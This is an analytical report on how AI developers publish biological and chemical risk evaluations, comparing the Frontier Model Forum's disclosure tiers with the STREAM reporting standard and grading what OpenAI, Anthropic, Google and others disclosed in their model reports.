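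The records of a test can also contain laboratory methods. The Johns Hopkins Center is especially worried about specialised biological models, which might produce new designs for more dangerous pathogens, so a test could create the hazard it was meant to detect. It recommends using harmless microbes as stand-ins and withholding details of the results from the public. In 2024 it contrasted these models with chatbots, which it thought mainly made existing knowledge easier to get. That contrast is weaker now that developers also test general models for help with novel weapons.

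How much a developer can safely publish depends partly on what it finds. The Frontier Model Forum says that when a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may choose to keep most potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level. It also reports that some experts think developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks an ability. This approach makes sense for managing information hazards, but the public would learn least about the models it has most reason to worry about.

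### Evidence that disclosure causes harm

There are a few documented cases of attention hazards, in which public attention to biological weapons led others to pursue them without any leak of technical details. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan concluded from the Geneva Protocol, in which countries publicly renounced biological weapons, that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. It then developed its own and used them in the Second World War. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme, which Holtcamp says is believed to have failed.

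Holtcamp also describes how ordinary published science contributed to harm. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that caused lasting health problems after the Vietnam War. A reviewer looking for dangerous research would probably have let the thesis through.

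These cases show that people sometimes build weapons in response to public information, but not how often, and many published warnings may have had no such effect. In 2005 the US health department asked a journal not to publish a study of how terrorists could poison the milk supply. The journal published it anyway and argued that open inquiry makes the public safer. Holtcamp calls the study one of the most contentious in the field but mentions no attack that drew on it.

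The argument for keeping AI evaluation results confidential rests on predictions of harm. The Forum warns that reports may "unwittingly increase the very risks they seek to better understand", but it gives no example of an attacker who learned anything from one. The Johns Hopkins Center's concern that detailed results could become "misuse roadmaps" is also a prediction. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that publication is safe, because developers have been publishing detailed evaluations for just a few years and an attacker who had learned from one would have no reason to admit it. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating the danger does more harm than overestimating it.

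Secrecy can also slow research and the correction of errors. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that they said existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence to keep it from terrorists, which also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples of the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. An AI developer could similarly misjudge an alarming test result, and the error might last just as long if outsiders couldn't examine the test.

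Publishing an alarming result can also start work on a defence. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that a modified mouse virus had killed vaccinated mice, and readers worried that someone might do the same with smallpox. Some experts thought publication had helped, because it showed that a vaccine alone wouldn't be enough and prompted work on drugs.

### Safety or convenience

Outsiders can't tell whether a withheld detail is dangerous or just embarrassing. A company might withhold a task because it would help an attacker, or because any virologist would see that it was badly designed, and could call it an information hazard in either case. Biologists have the same problem. Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, wrote in a commentary on the toxin case that it is unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

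The differences in what companies disclose give some reason for suspicion. Pannu and colleagues compared what 12 AI developers had made public about their biological testing by March 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed approaches, four others had made brief statements, and six had published nothing. All of them could have cited the same information hazards, so hazards alone don't explain why some said so much less. Some of the six silent companies may have had no tests to report, but the public couldn't tell whether that was the reason.

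Governments can be just as hard to check. Years after the H5N1 dispute, a US health department panel approved two more projects in the same laboratories without announcing it. After *Science* reported this and critics protested, officials publicised the projects but didn't release the risk reviews, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*.

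Some practices make secrecy harder to misuse. A developer can give a separate reason for each omission, so that readers at least know whether the omission is meant to protect the public or the developer's business. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks for an explanation of what limited publication and how the developer dealt with the risk of selective reporting. SecureBio says whether its redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it doesn't let developers remove results because they are unfavourable. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) attributes a similar limit to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

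It also matters who decides that something is hazardous. SecureBio uses a standard set of dangerous requests, consults academics, civil society groups and governments, or does both. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a formal procedure for judging claims that something is hazardous. Before running a test, when it doesn't yet know whether the result will be embarrassing, a developer could also decide what it will publish. That wouldn't work for every unexpected result, but it would make later exceptions visible.

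*Evaluation Cards* also mentions cryptographic commitments, which suit information that only needs to stay secret for a limited time. The developer runs a confidential document through a mathematical function that produces a short code, and publishes the code. When it later releases the document, anyone can run the same function and check that the codes match. A match proves that nobody has altered the document since the code was made, but an independent reviewer still has to read the document to judge whether there was a good reason to withhold it.

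Defenders of secrecy can concede that companies sometimes have bad motives, because a plan for an attack is just as dangerous if the company that withheld it was also protecting its reputation. They can also point out that a developer can publish withheld results later but can't take back published ones. If the worst outcome is a pandemic, even a small chance of helping an attacker could outweigh a large gain in public understanding. People outside the company can still see confidential evidence. The Johns Hopkins Center recommends giving the public partial information and giving some experts outside government secure access to the rest.

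The argument for confidentiality is convincing for attack plans, dangerous transcripts and working jailbreaks, but much weaker for sample sizes, baselines and hours of elicitation, which would hardly help an attacker. Delaying disclosure is also not always reversible, because nobody can recall an open-weight model if the withheld results turn out to be alarming. The argument also depends on outside experts being able to get secure access, which the journals and the NSABB asked for in the H5N1 case and didn't get.

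## Two standards for what developers should publish

Two documents from 2025 give practical instructions based on the arguments for openness and secrecy. In March, the Frontier Model Forum, which was mainly worried about harmful disclosure, sorted the details of a biosecurity evaluation into three tiers according to who should see them. In August, McCaslin and colleagues, who were mainly worried about uninformative reports, published STREAM, a checklist of what readers need to judge a test. Their recommendations match on most details but differ on how much to publish about elicitation and about what the results mean.

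### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

Member companies fund the Frontier Model Forum through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The Forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The tiers came out of the Forum's expert discussions and reflect preliminary thinking among these companies, which were in effect proposing how much they themselves should reveal.

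As a starting rule, the Frontier Model Forum would share a detail more widely only if it were highly confident that doing so wouldn't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

The public tier includes the research question, the scientific field, the general method, the models tested, an example task, how the testers calculated their results, the main findings and the study's limitations. If people took part, the report should describe their expertise and give their scores. If the benchmark is already public, the developer should publish its methods and results in full.

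Trusted networks can see more than the public. These networks are made up of government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and intermediary organisations. They may receive the full threat model, detailed methods, elicitation techniques and detailed analysis of what the results mean for risk. For the most serious threats, the Forum would withhold most of the threat model from them too.

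The private tier is for people who have to act on the information, such as the developer, the evaluator or a national security agency. It covers specific weaknesses in a model, the training data that made a model better at a biological benchmark, and private datasets, including confidential test questions.

The Forum lists 18 items and marks eight as dependent on the result. An example task moves out of the public tier if it specifies hazardous information. A method of analysis moves to trusted networks if describing it would reveal which of a model's abilities are useful for misuse. The main findings may have to stay confidential if they confirm a new biological threat. Some information can instead be shared more widely. For example, trusted networks can learn that a model has a weakness if the account identifies neither the model nor the method.

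The Forum says that developers should identify a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. It also says that they shouldn't publish a model's identity if the results reveal a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. These recommendations conflict when a public model has such a weakness. Leaving out the name may work in an academic paper that compares several models, but a system card is about one named model, so the developer would have to withhold the finding instead.

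### Should a claim of safety require more openness?

Some experts wanted more openness about claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They argued that a test of such a model gives attackers little to use, and that outsiders need the details to check the claim.

Developers' conclusions about whether their models are dangerous need checking. A developer that wrongly concludes its model is dangerous cuts some customers off from useful help, while one that wrongly concludes its model is safe may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards.

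The assumption that openness is harmless in these cases is weaker, because it depends on the test result being correct. If the testers made too little effort to bring out the model's abilities, the developer will publish details about a dangerous model, believing it is harmless. Some test material is also dangerous whatever the model scored. For example, a marking scheme contains the correct answers even if the model got every question wrong.

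The principle also has to apply to each claim separately, because a developer can make both kinds of claim about one model. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as though it had crossed CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, but placed it below CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Under this principle, Anthropic could say little about the CB-1 tests but would owe readers a full explanation of why it placed the model below CB-2, including more of the red-teamers' comments that decided the placement.

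Requiring developers to disclose more when they claim a model is safe also changes their incentives. A developer with a borderline result can claim that the model is below the threshold and expose its tests to criticism, or it can say that the model may have crossed the threshold and publish little more than a risk level. If the stronger safeguards are already in place, the second option has little downside and avoids an argument. This rewards caution, but it also lets a developer avoid scrutiny by warning vaguely of danger.

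A developer without those safeguards has the opposite incentive. Admitting that the model has crossed the threshold could delay its release, so the developer would rather claim that the model is safe. The extra openness is most valuable in this case, because the developer gains most from a mistaken claim.

A developer that declares its model dangerous still needs to provide evidence, because it must then show that its safeguards keep users from reaching the dangerous ability. Outsiders have as much reason to check this claim as a claim that the model lacks the ability, but some of the details they would need are among the most dangerous to publish.

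### How STREAM works

STREAM is short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its eight authors include Tegan McCaslin, an independent researcher, Tom Reed and Luca Righetti of GovAI, and Seth Donoughe, one of the creators of the Virology Capabilities Test. They built on a checklist Righetti had developed for analysing such reports. The three lead authors each expanded it separately, then combined their drafts and asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies for comments. Five people used a late draft to grade two real model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

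The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. Each criterion sets a minimum and gives a longer list of information needed for full credit. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Criteria | Example of a minimum | What full credit adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | One test question and a sample answer, redacted if necessary | Whether the question is typical of the test |
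| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions the model attempted | If the developer used only part of a test, the full number and how it chose the part |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get round them | How hard they tried, or why they didn't |
| Model performance | 3 | A confidence interval or similar measure of uncertainty | How many times the developer ran the test |
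| Baseline | 5 | The number of human participants and their qualifications | How the developer recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | The developer's conclusion about risk and its effect on the company's decisions | How much each test contributed, and what other evidence mattered |

A grader gives half a point if the report contains the minimum information, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the additional information. Some criteria are alternatives, so those about human graders don't apply to a test that a computer marks, for instance, and a multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet only 20 of the 28. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

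The information must also be in the model report itself, so that readers have all the evidence in one place. A developer gets no credit for the experts' scores if they appear only in the benchmark's own paper.

Under the criteria on interpretation, the developer should report its final verdict and any notable disagreements about the results, which readers of the Mythos 5.1 system card couldn't see. It should say how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and how much the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months. It should also state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it recorded this before running the tests. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that such a statement needn't be binding. A developer can change its mind as long as readers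 can see what it originally expected.

STREAM assesses how well a developer reports an evaluation, not whether the test is good or the conclusion is true. A company could score well by candidly describing a test of ten badly written questions, because readers would have enough information to find the flaws.

McCaslin and colleagues concede that some criteria apply only in certain circumstances, and that outsiders often won't notice when a developer leaves out something it should have disclosed. Each reported test is graded separately, so a company could make its report look better by omitting its worst-documented test. The criteria on interpretation partly guard against this by covering other evidence, but they depend on the company's honesty. Grading also takes judgement. Reed and colleagues usually had two of the three graders assess each test separately, then settled differences in a meeting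 of all three, occasionally by majority vote.

### Attestation

STREAM doesn't require developers to publish dangerous information or trade secrets. A developer can withhold such details and still satisfy a criterion by providing an attestation from an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. The developer first states in the model report that it has withheld details and shared them with that party. The party then examines the details and publishes the attestation, which confirms that it has seen them and gives its conclusions.

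Reed and colleagues followed this rule when they graded real reports. They also recommend attestations for elicitation, in which an outsider would see the full methods and publicly confirm that the testers followed good practice.

A useful attestation describes what the reviewers saw, what they checked for themselves, what they couldn't check, and whether they agreed with the developer. Without those details, "An independent institute reviewed our evaluation" could mean that someone read all the transcripts or attended a presentation.

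Readers also need to know about the reviewers. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every report of an AI evaluation describe the evaluators' expertise and background, their access to the model, how they were chosen and who paid them. They scored 20 reports by developers and outside groups, from 2023 to 2025, on their coverage of nine such subjects. Selection and payment were covered worst, averaging 0.15 out of 2. If attestations also omit this information, readers will have to trust a reviewer they know very little about.

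Even a good attestation replaces many possible critics with one, and one critic wasn't enough in the Vioxx case. Attestation works better when a developer withholds a few details than when it withholds a whole report.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 70% on a private test of 30 questions about failed virology experiments, and that experts scored 60%. The model seems to have beaten the experts.

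It got 21 questions right. If the developer had written 30 different questions of the same kind, the model might have got 18 or 25 right. A confidence interval estimates the size of this effect. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the usual approximation to the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 70% on 30 questions has a standard error of about 8.4 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 86%. The experts' score of 60% is well inside that interval, so the model could be slightly worse than the experts or far better.

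With 300 questions, the same 70% score has an interval of roughly 65% to 75%, which no longer includes the experts' 60%. The experts' score is also an estimate, but if it too came from 300 answers, the interval for the model's lead would be about 2 to 18 percentage points, still above zero.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), makes the same point. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the uncertainty interval for its score is 74% to 89%, so a model that gets 87 right may be no better.

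Now suppose the developer left the model's refusals on and didn't say so. Of the 30 questions, the model answered 21 correctly and 3 incorrectly, and it refused 6, which the grader marked as wrong. The model was right on 87.5% of the 24 questions it attempted. Its score without refusals could be anything from 70% to 90%, depending on how it would have done on the six it refused.

The published 70% is a fair measure for an ordinary user but may be far too low for someone with a jailbreak. A larger test wouldn't solve this problem. If the model refused 60 of 300 questions, the developer could report a narrow interval of 65% to 75%, but it would still describe only the model with refusals on. Under STREAM, the developer would have to say that the refusals were on and should say how many questions they affected, which would take one sentence.

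An attestation could provide more evidence without revealing the questions. Suppose an outside institute runs the six refused questions on a version of the model without refusals and reports that the model answered five correctly. The score rises to 26 out of 30, or 87%. Even on a cautious calculation, the lower bound of the 95% interval is now about 70%, so the model is clearly ahead of a 60% baseline on a small test that had seemed inconclusive.

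The next table sorts the details of this invented test. The Forum doesn't specifically discuss refusals, but their number belongs in the public tier because it helps readers interpret the score and would be of little use to an attacker.

| Detail | Forum's tier | Treatment under STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| What the test measures and the number of questions | Public | Public |
| The two scores, with their intervals | Public | Public |
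| The experts' qualifications | Public | Public |
| One question with the name of the virus removed | Public | Public |
| The six refusals | Public | Public |
| Hours spent on elicitation | Public | Public |
| The prompts and any extra training used in elicitation | Trusted networks | Public, or withheld with an attestation |
| The developer's detailed reasoning from the score to the risk level | Trusted networks | Public, except for sensitive parts |
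| The pathogen and attack steps that the test represents | Trusted networks, or private for the gravest threats | Not required |
| A prompt that gets round the refusals | Private, at least until the developer fixes the problem | Withheld, if an outside party has seen it |
| The other 29 questions and their answers | Private | Not required |

### Where the standards conflict

The biggest practical disagreement is over elicitation. STREAM requires developers to state at least how they prompted the model, how many answers they generated and how they chose among them, what tools the model had, and what software guided the model through the task. Full credit requires much more detail, including limits on time and length, the data used for any extra training, and example prompts if possible.

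The Frontier Model Forum reserves most of this for trusted networks because its experts couldn't agree on making it public. Settling disagreements in favour of secrecy gives the most cautious participants something close to a veto. The Forum would let developers publish the number of hours spent, but that is a weak substitute, since 100 hours of poor prompting may achieve less than 10 hours of good prompting.

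A score can mislead readers who don't know how the developer chose among several answers. Suppose the model in the worked example had five tries at each question, while the experts had one, and the developer counted a question as correct if any of the five was right. If every try had the same independent chance of success, a model with only a 21% chance per try would score about 70%, because 1 − 0.79⁵ is about 0.69. Real tries aren't independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the extra tries would raise its score by less. Even so, a model that scored 70% could be well below the experts, or well above them if it refused some questions and the developer didn't disclose this.

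McCaslin and colleagues have the better argument on these basic settings, because telling the public that a model had five tries and a search tool would help an attacker very little. The Forum's caution makes more sense for a custom training method that greatly improves a model's biological abilities, particularly if the weights are public and anyone could apply the method. An attestation could cover that method, and the report could list the other settings.

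The two standards conflict less over threat models than they appear to. The Forum would restrict only a fully specified threat model. STREAM requires developers to publish the type of attacker, the general form of misuse and the abilities that would matter. Its sample text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. Anthropic's public description of CB-1, which leaves out the pathogen and the hardest steps, is close to what both documents recommend.

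The STREAM template suggests that developers explain a test's relevance by relating the model's abilities to current bottlenecks, the steps at which attackers are likely to fail. Saying that laboratory troubleshooting is difficult reveals nothing new, but naming a particular step that a model has just made easy could be an attention hazard. In that case, the Forum's rule is safer. The developer can still describe in general terms the kind of skill the test measures and have an outside expert confirm that it matters.

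The documents also differ on how much of a developer's interpretation should be public. The Forum would publish a general risk level but share the detailed reasoning behind it only with trusted networks, though it allows some public detail when the results aren't hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to connect its public conclusion to particular pieces of evidence, which serves public accountability much better. Some reasons may need redacting, such as a description of the exact task at which a model excelled, but a developer can safely explain that it gave a test little weight because the questions were too easy.

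Finally, the standards differ on whether developers should disclose that they have withheld information. A developer can follow the Forum's tiers without telling the public that it has withheld anything, so readers can't tell a confidential analysis from one the developer never did. To get credit under STREAM for a withheld detail, the developer has to acknowledge the omission and let someone else inspect the material. This makes it harder for a developer to conceal a badly designed test by claiming that the details are too dangerous to publish.

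STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, while the tiers also apply to uplift trials and red-teaming. STREAM's own example of a risk conclusion relies mainly on an uplift trial, which its criteria weren't designed to cover.

### Revisions and adoption

Both documents were meant to be revised. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, which has entries up to July 31, 2026, still lists the March 2025 tiers but no revised edition. McCaslin and colleagues called their first version a starting point, and it was still the latest when Reed and colleagues used it in October 2025.

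Both standards are also voluntary. A developer can adopt parts of STREAM without mentioning it, so adoption is easier to judge from the contents of model reports than from announcements. Reed and colleagues found that all three of the spring 2025 reports they examined lacked example questions, full elicitation details and a statement of what would have changed the conclusion. Those reports predate STREAM, so they show which of its criteria were new but not whether developers have followed the standard.

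Government bodies have since given similar advice. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a guide to automated tests that includes experiments on elicitation. ISED, writing as a member of the network, distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies, and the system's developers or owners, much as the Forum does. But its presumption is the opposite of the Forum's. It says evaluators should be as transparent as possible and decide deliberately what to withhold. It also says they should disclose conflicts of interest, which the Forum's list omits.

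Neither of the 2025 documents explains how developers should report whether their safeguards work, even though a developer relies on those safeguards once it has declared its model dangerous. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations for filling this gap. It notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

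## What published model reports contain and leave out

Two months after STREAM appeared, Reed and colleagues used it to grade three model reports from the spring of 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They considered only companies that had promised to test for biological and chemical risks. Some other developers had released flagship models without a report, or had written too little about biology to be worth grading. The three companies were therefore among the most open at the time, and a typical developer would probably have done worse.

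### Grades for three reports

Reed and colleagues sent their provisional grades and reasons to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising the grades. Two people independently graded most of the tests, but because time was short, only one person graded the Gemini 2.5 Pro report before the joint discussion. All three graders had helped write STREAM, so they were judging companies by their own idea of a good report. However, they published their reasons, so companies and readers can contest each grade separately.

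For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the reports contained the minimum information, and for eight of those 16, at least one earned full credit. No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly.

The paper also mentions 28 criteria, which is STREAM's full list, including alternatives. Three criteria apply only if people grade the answers, and three only if a model does. Another three apply if the developer has a human baseline, and two if it doesn't, so at most 23 can apply to any one test.

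The figure of 16 is a composite, because Reed and colleagues took the best grade that any test in any report received for each criterion. No single report met all 16, and individual tests did much worse. Anthropic's best-documented test at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria, and Google's met 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for ProtocolQA, its test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological threats.

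Much of this gap had nothing to do with secrecy. All three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google reported confidence intervals but not the human experts' scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI reported the experts' scores but no labelled intervals. Neither detail can have been too dangerous to publish if a competitor had already published the equivalent. Some other missing details, such as the number of questions in a test, were available in the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and developers needed only to copy them into their reports.

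The seven criteria that nobody met are harder to explain. They include sample questions, full elicitation details and the conditions that would change the conclusion. Companies may have had security or commercial reasons for leaving out the first two, or may not have thought to include them. The security reason is weak for sample questions, because OpenAI had published a redacted one in 2024.

Developers can state what would have changed their conclusions without including any biological information. OpenAI and Anthropic each had some of what such a statement requires. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark. Neither company explained how it would combine results above or below several thresholds into a verdict. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may want to weigh the evidence as a whole, which makes the verdict difficult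 to specify in advance. They suggest publishing an indicative set of results that would point to a substantially higher risk than expected.

### What the omissions concealed

Counting the criteria gives every gap equal weight, but some matter much more than others. Reed and colleagues worked through one example from each company.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six tests. The new model scored somewhat higher on each, but readers couldn't tell whether it had gone from poor to mediocre or from good to better than a specialist. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from the tests' own papers and from a RAND study. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A developer can reasonably treat a score below the experts' as a sign of low risk, but Gemini didn't clearly score below them on any of the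 six tests.

The added baseline on the virology test is unfair to the humans because the experts had answered a harder version. They had to identify every correct statement, while Gemini only had to choose one answer. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch beside their chart.

The same difference in format hid an improvement in OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the single-answer version, which suggests no progress in virology. SecureBio later ran both models on the harder version, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1.

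The format of a question affects how easily it can be guessed. If a question has five statements, a guesser will pick the single correct one one time in five, but will correctly mark all five as correct or incorrect only one time in 32. The single-answer version also rewards partial knowledge, because a model can recognise one correct statement without understanding the rest. Two models of different ability can then get the same score, especially if both are near the highest score that the test's flaws allow.

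OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation of the harder one only after the o3 report came out. But the report did not explain how the format might affect the result, as OpenAI had done when it altered ProtocolQA.

Anthropic reported a score on a private set of 33 questions about "biological weapons" and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but published none of the questions. Readers couldn't tell whether the test asked the model to recall facts or plan a project, or whether it called for outlines or technical detail. A model that recalls facts well is much less worrying than one that plans well, so readers couldn't interpret the score. Reed and colleagues think publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed would usually be enough, and would leak little of the test into other models' training data.

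Google's omission probably misled readers most, because it affected every benchmark in the biology section and made the model look less capable than it was. It was also the easiest to correct, since anyone could look up the missing scores, while nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could supply what Anthropic left out.

### Differences between developers

Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI in June 2025, covered more companies but applied a much lower standard, counting a model as tested if its developer gave at least a line or two about methods and results. By their count, Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI reported four for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Google's reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's on Llama 4 was less comprehensive. The other four companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had released nothing about whether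 they had run such tests.

Anthropic, the most forthcoming company, still left out details that no attacker could use. For one trial, it set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people had scored 25%, which put the threshold at 125%. Anthropic didn't publish the range of possible scores, so Ho and Berg couldn't work out what a model would have to do to reach the threshold. They also found that companies often failed to state who had done the red-teaming.

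Later in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, compared what eight developers disclosed about newer models. The comparison included the Chinese developer Z.ai in place of Mistral.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical tests disclosed | Details of method | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Six, split between help for novices and help for advanced research programmes | Elicitation, baselines, thresholds | 12 |
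| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Five, and outside testing by SecureBio | Elicitation, expert baselines, scores | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Multiple-choice tests, and open-ended questions assessed by experts | Scores, baselines | 3 |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Four benchmarks | Scores | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | A statement that experts had designed evaluations | None | – |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | None | None | – |
| DeepSeek, R1 | None | None | – |
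| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None | None | – |

The most obvious change since June was that xAI had begun to publish biological results. But the Future of Life Institute found no capability threshold attached to the four scores, so readers could not tell what xAI thought they implied. Meta said its tests were meant to determine whether Llama 4 could meaningfully help people plan or carry out attacks with biological weapons, but it did not describe the tests' method or scope.

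Similar test names can also mislead readers who compare companies. xAI used a text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test, although many of the original questions include images. Google and OpenAI used the single-answer format on an early set of questions, while Anthropic used the harder format. Differences among the four published scores therefore reflect both the models' abilities and the difficulty of each company's version.

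Google's entry shows why the missing baselines mattered. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google had placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below even its "alert threshold", the point at which Google looks for early signs of danger. That may have been right, since Google's definition concerns severe harm in the real world and Google also had experts judge the model's open-ended answers. But readers who were told only that Gemini had improved on older models had no reason to question the classification. If they had known that it had beaten experts on three tests, they would have wanted a fuller explanation.

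The institute also credits Google with publishing human and expert baselines, but Reed and colleagues found none for the benchmarks. Google may have changed the report between the two readings, or the institute may have given credit for a baseline mentioned somewhere in the report without checking whether each test had one.

Early disclosure matters most for open-weight models because their developers can't recall them. Yet several of the companies in the table that disclosed least make such models, including R1, GLM-4.6 and Llama 4.

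The companies that disclosed nothing may still have run tests, since the institute's comparison covers only disclosures. Open weights don't fully explain the lack of disclosure, because Alibaba also disclosed nothing about the biological abilities of Qwen3-Max, a closed model. Outside testers can supply some of the missing information, because they don't need anyone's permission to test a model they can download. Ho and Berg mention studies by the RAND Corporation that together covered more than 30 language models. However, some outside comparisons up to that time had withheld the models' names, so readers couldn't tell which ones to worry about.

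### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI now publishes much more than it did in 2025. The Future of Life Institute cited five pages on biology in the GPT-5 report, while Turner found biological material on 16 pages of the November 2026 report on GPT-6.2. Longer reports aren't always better, so the comparison below covers what the reports contain. It is an informal reading against the gaps of 2025, not a STREAM score.

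OpenAI has improved how it organises its results. For GPT-6.2, it separates the tests for the High and Critical thresholds from a third group that is only informational, so readers can see which results could have affected which rating. OpenAI also seems to have dealt with the format problem that hid o3's progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life sciences research, lists a "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting" test in its contents.

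OpenAI also explains more about why a test is relevant. A new benchmark, EUREKA-Bench, tests whether the model can invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, and scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. OpenAI's reason for the test, as Turner quotes it, is that scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate. This gives readers reasoning they can dispute, which they didn't have for Anthropic's 33 questions.

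Another new test, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out with no human guidance after the start. The model had to design experiments on three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result. That candour is useful, and better than an arbitrary number. But OpenAI had therefore set no score on this test that would have counted against the model, so readers still don't know what result would have changed its conclusion.

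Turner shows that OpenAI deliberately withheld findings from a biosecurity exercise. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get sensitive information about biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no safeguards. It describes the experts' instructions and the security of the exercise, and explains that publishing the findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. It also quotes the experts' overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

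Quoting from the experts' internal report is a sensible way to handle an attention hazard, and much more informative than saying nothing. It falls short of an attestation because OpenAI chose which sentences to quote. The experts also used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who is looking for ideas, so their verdict is fair evidence about that kind of user but doesn't show what a patient specialist could get from the same model. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes help for experts, so the exercise only partly answers whether the model reaches it.

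In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed commentary on the report, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that scores fell slightly from the previous model on the High tests and rose slightly overall on the Critical tests. He doubts that the model belongs at Critical for biology but isn't confident about it. SecureBio's own tests also gave mixed results. GPT-6.2 Astra gained about three percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test and improved modestly on a test about human pathogens, but did worse in molecular biology and in highly specialised knowledge. When a developer and an outside group both find mixed results using different tests, a mistake in one test is a less likely explanation.

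SecureBio's report also helps address the shortage of comparisons between companies, which Ho and Berg had identified. It puts named models from several developers on one chart, all tested the same way, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio discloses that the scores exclude questions a model refused to answer, so readers can take them as a measure of underlying ability rather than of the help an ordinary customer would get. The scores could still be somewhat too high or too low if the refused questions were harder or easier than the rest.

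OpenAI has become more careful about uncertainty, at least in places. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for the results of a jailbreak test that includes biological prompts. OpenAI ran the test without the model's production classifiers and warned readers not to make too much of older models' lower scores, because the attacks had been built to defeat those models. Without that warning, the comparison would have exaggerated the new model's improvement.

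Anthropic's reports disclosed more from the start, and their remaining gaps are different. The September 2026 report on Mythos 5.1 includes baselines and individual thresholds, but it still has no sample from the long virology tasks and no explanation of the threshold Anthropic set for them.

Anthropic also now puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a danger in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of its report on Claude Mythos Preview. There is a good case for this, since several benchmarks no longer distinguish one strong model from another. But an overall assessment gives outsiders fewer fixed points to check, so Anthropic has more need to explain how it weighed the evidence.

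Some verdicts now depend on verdicts about earlier models. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic placed the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, and judged that its chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. To check this, a reader needs the June report on Mythos 5, whose CB-2 verdict was unusually uncertain. Comparing a new model with an old one is an efficient way to test, but any error in the older judgement carries over, and someone who reads only the newer report may not notice the uncertainty.

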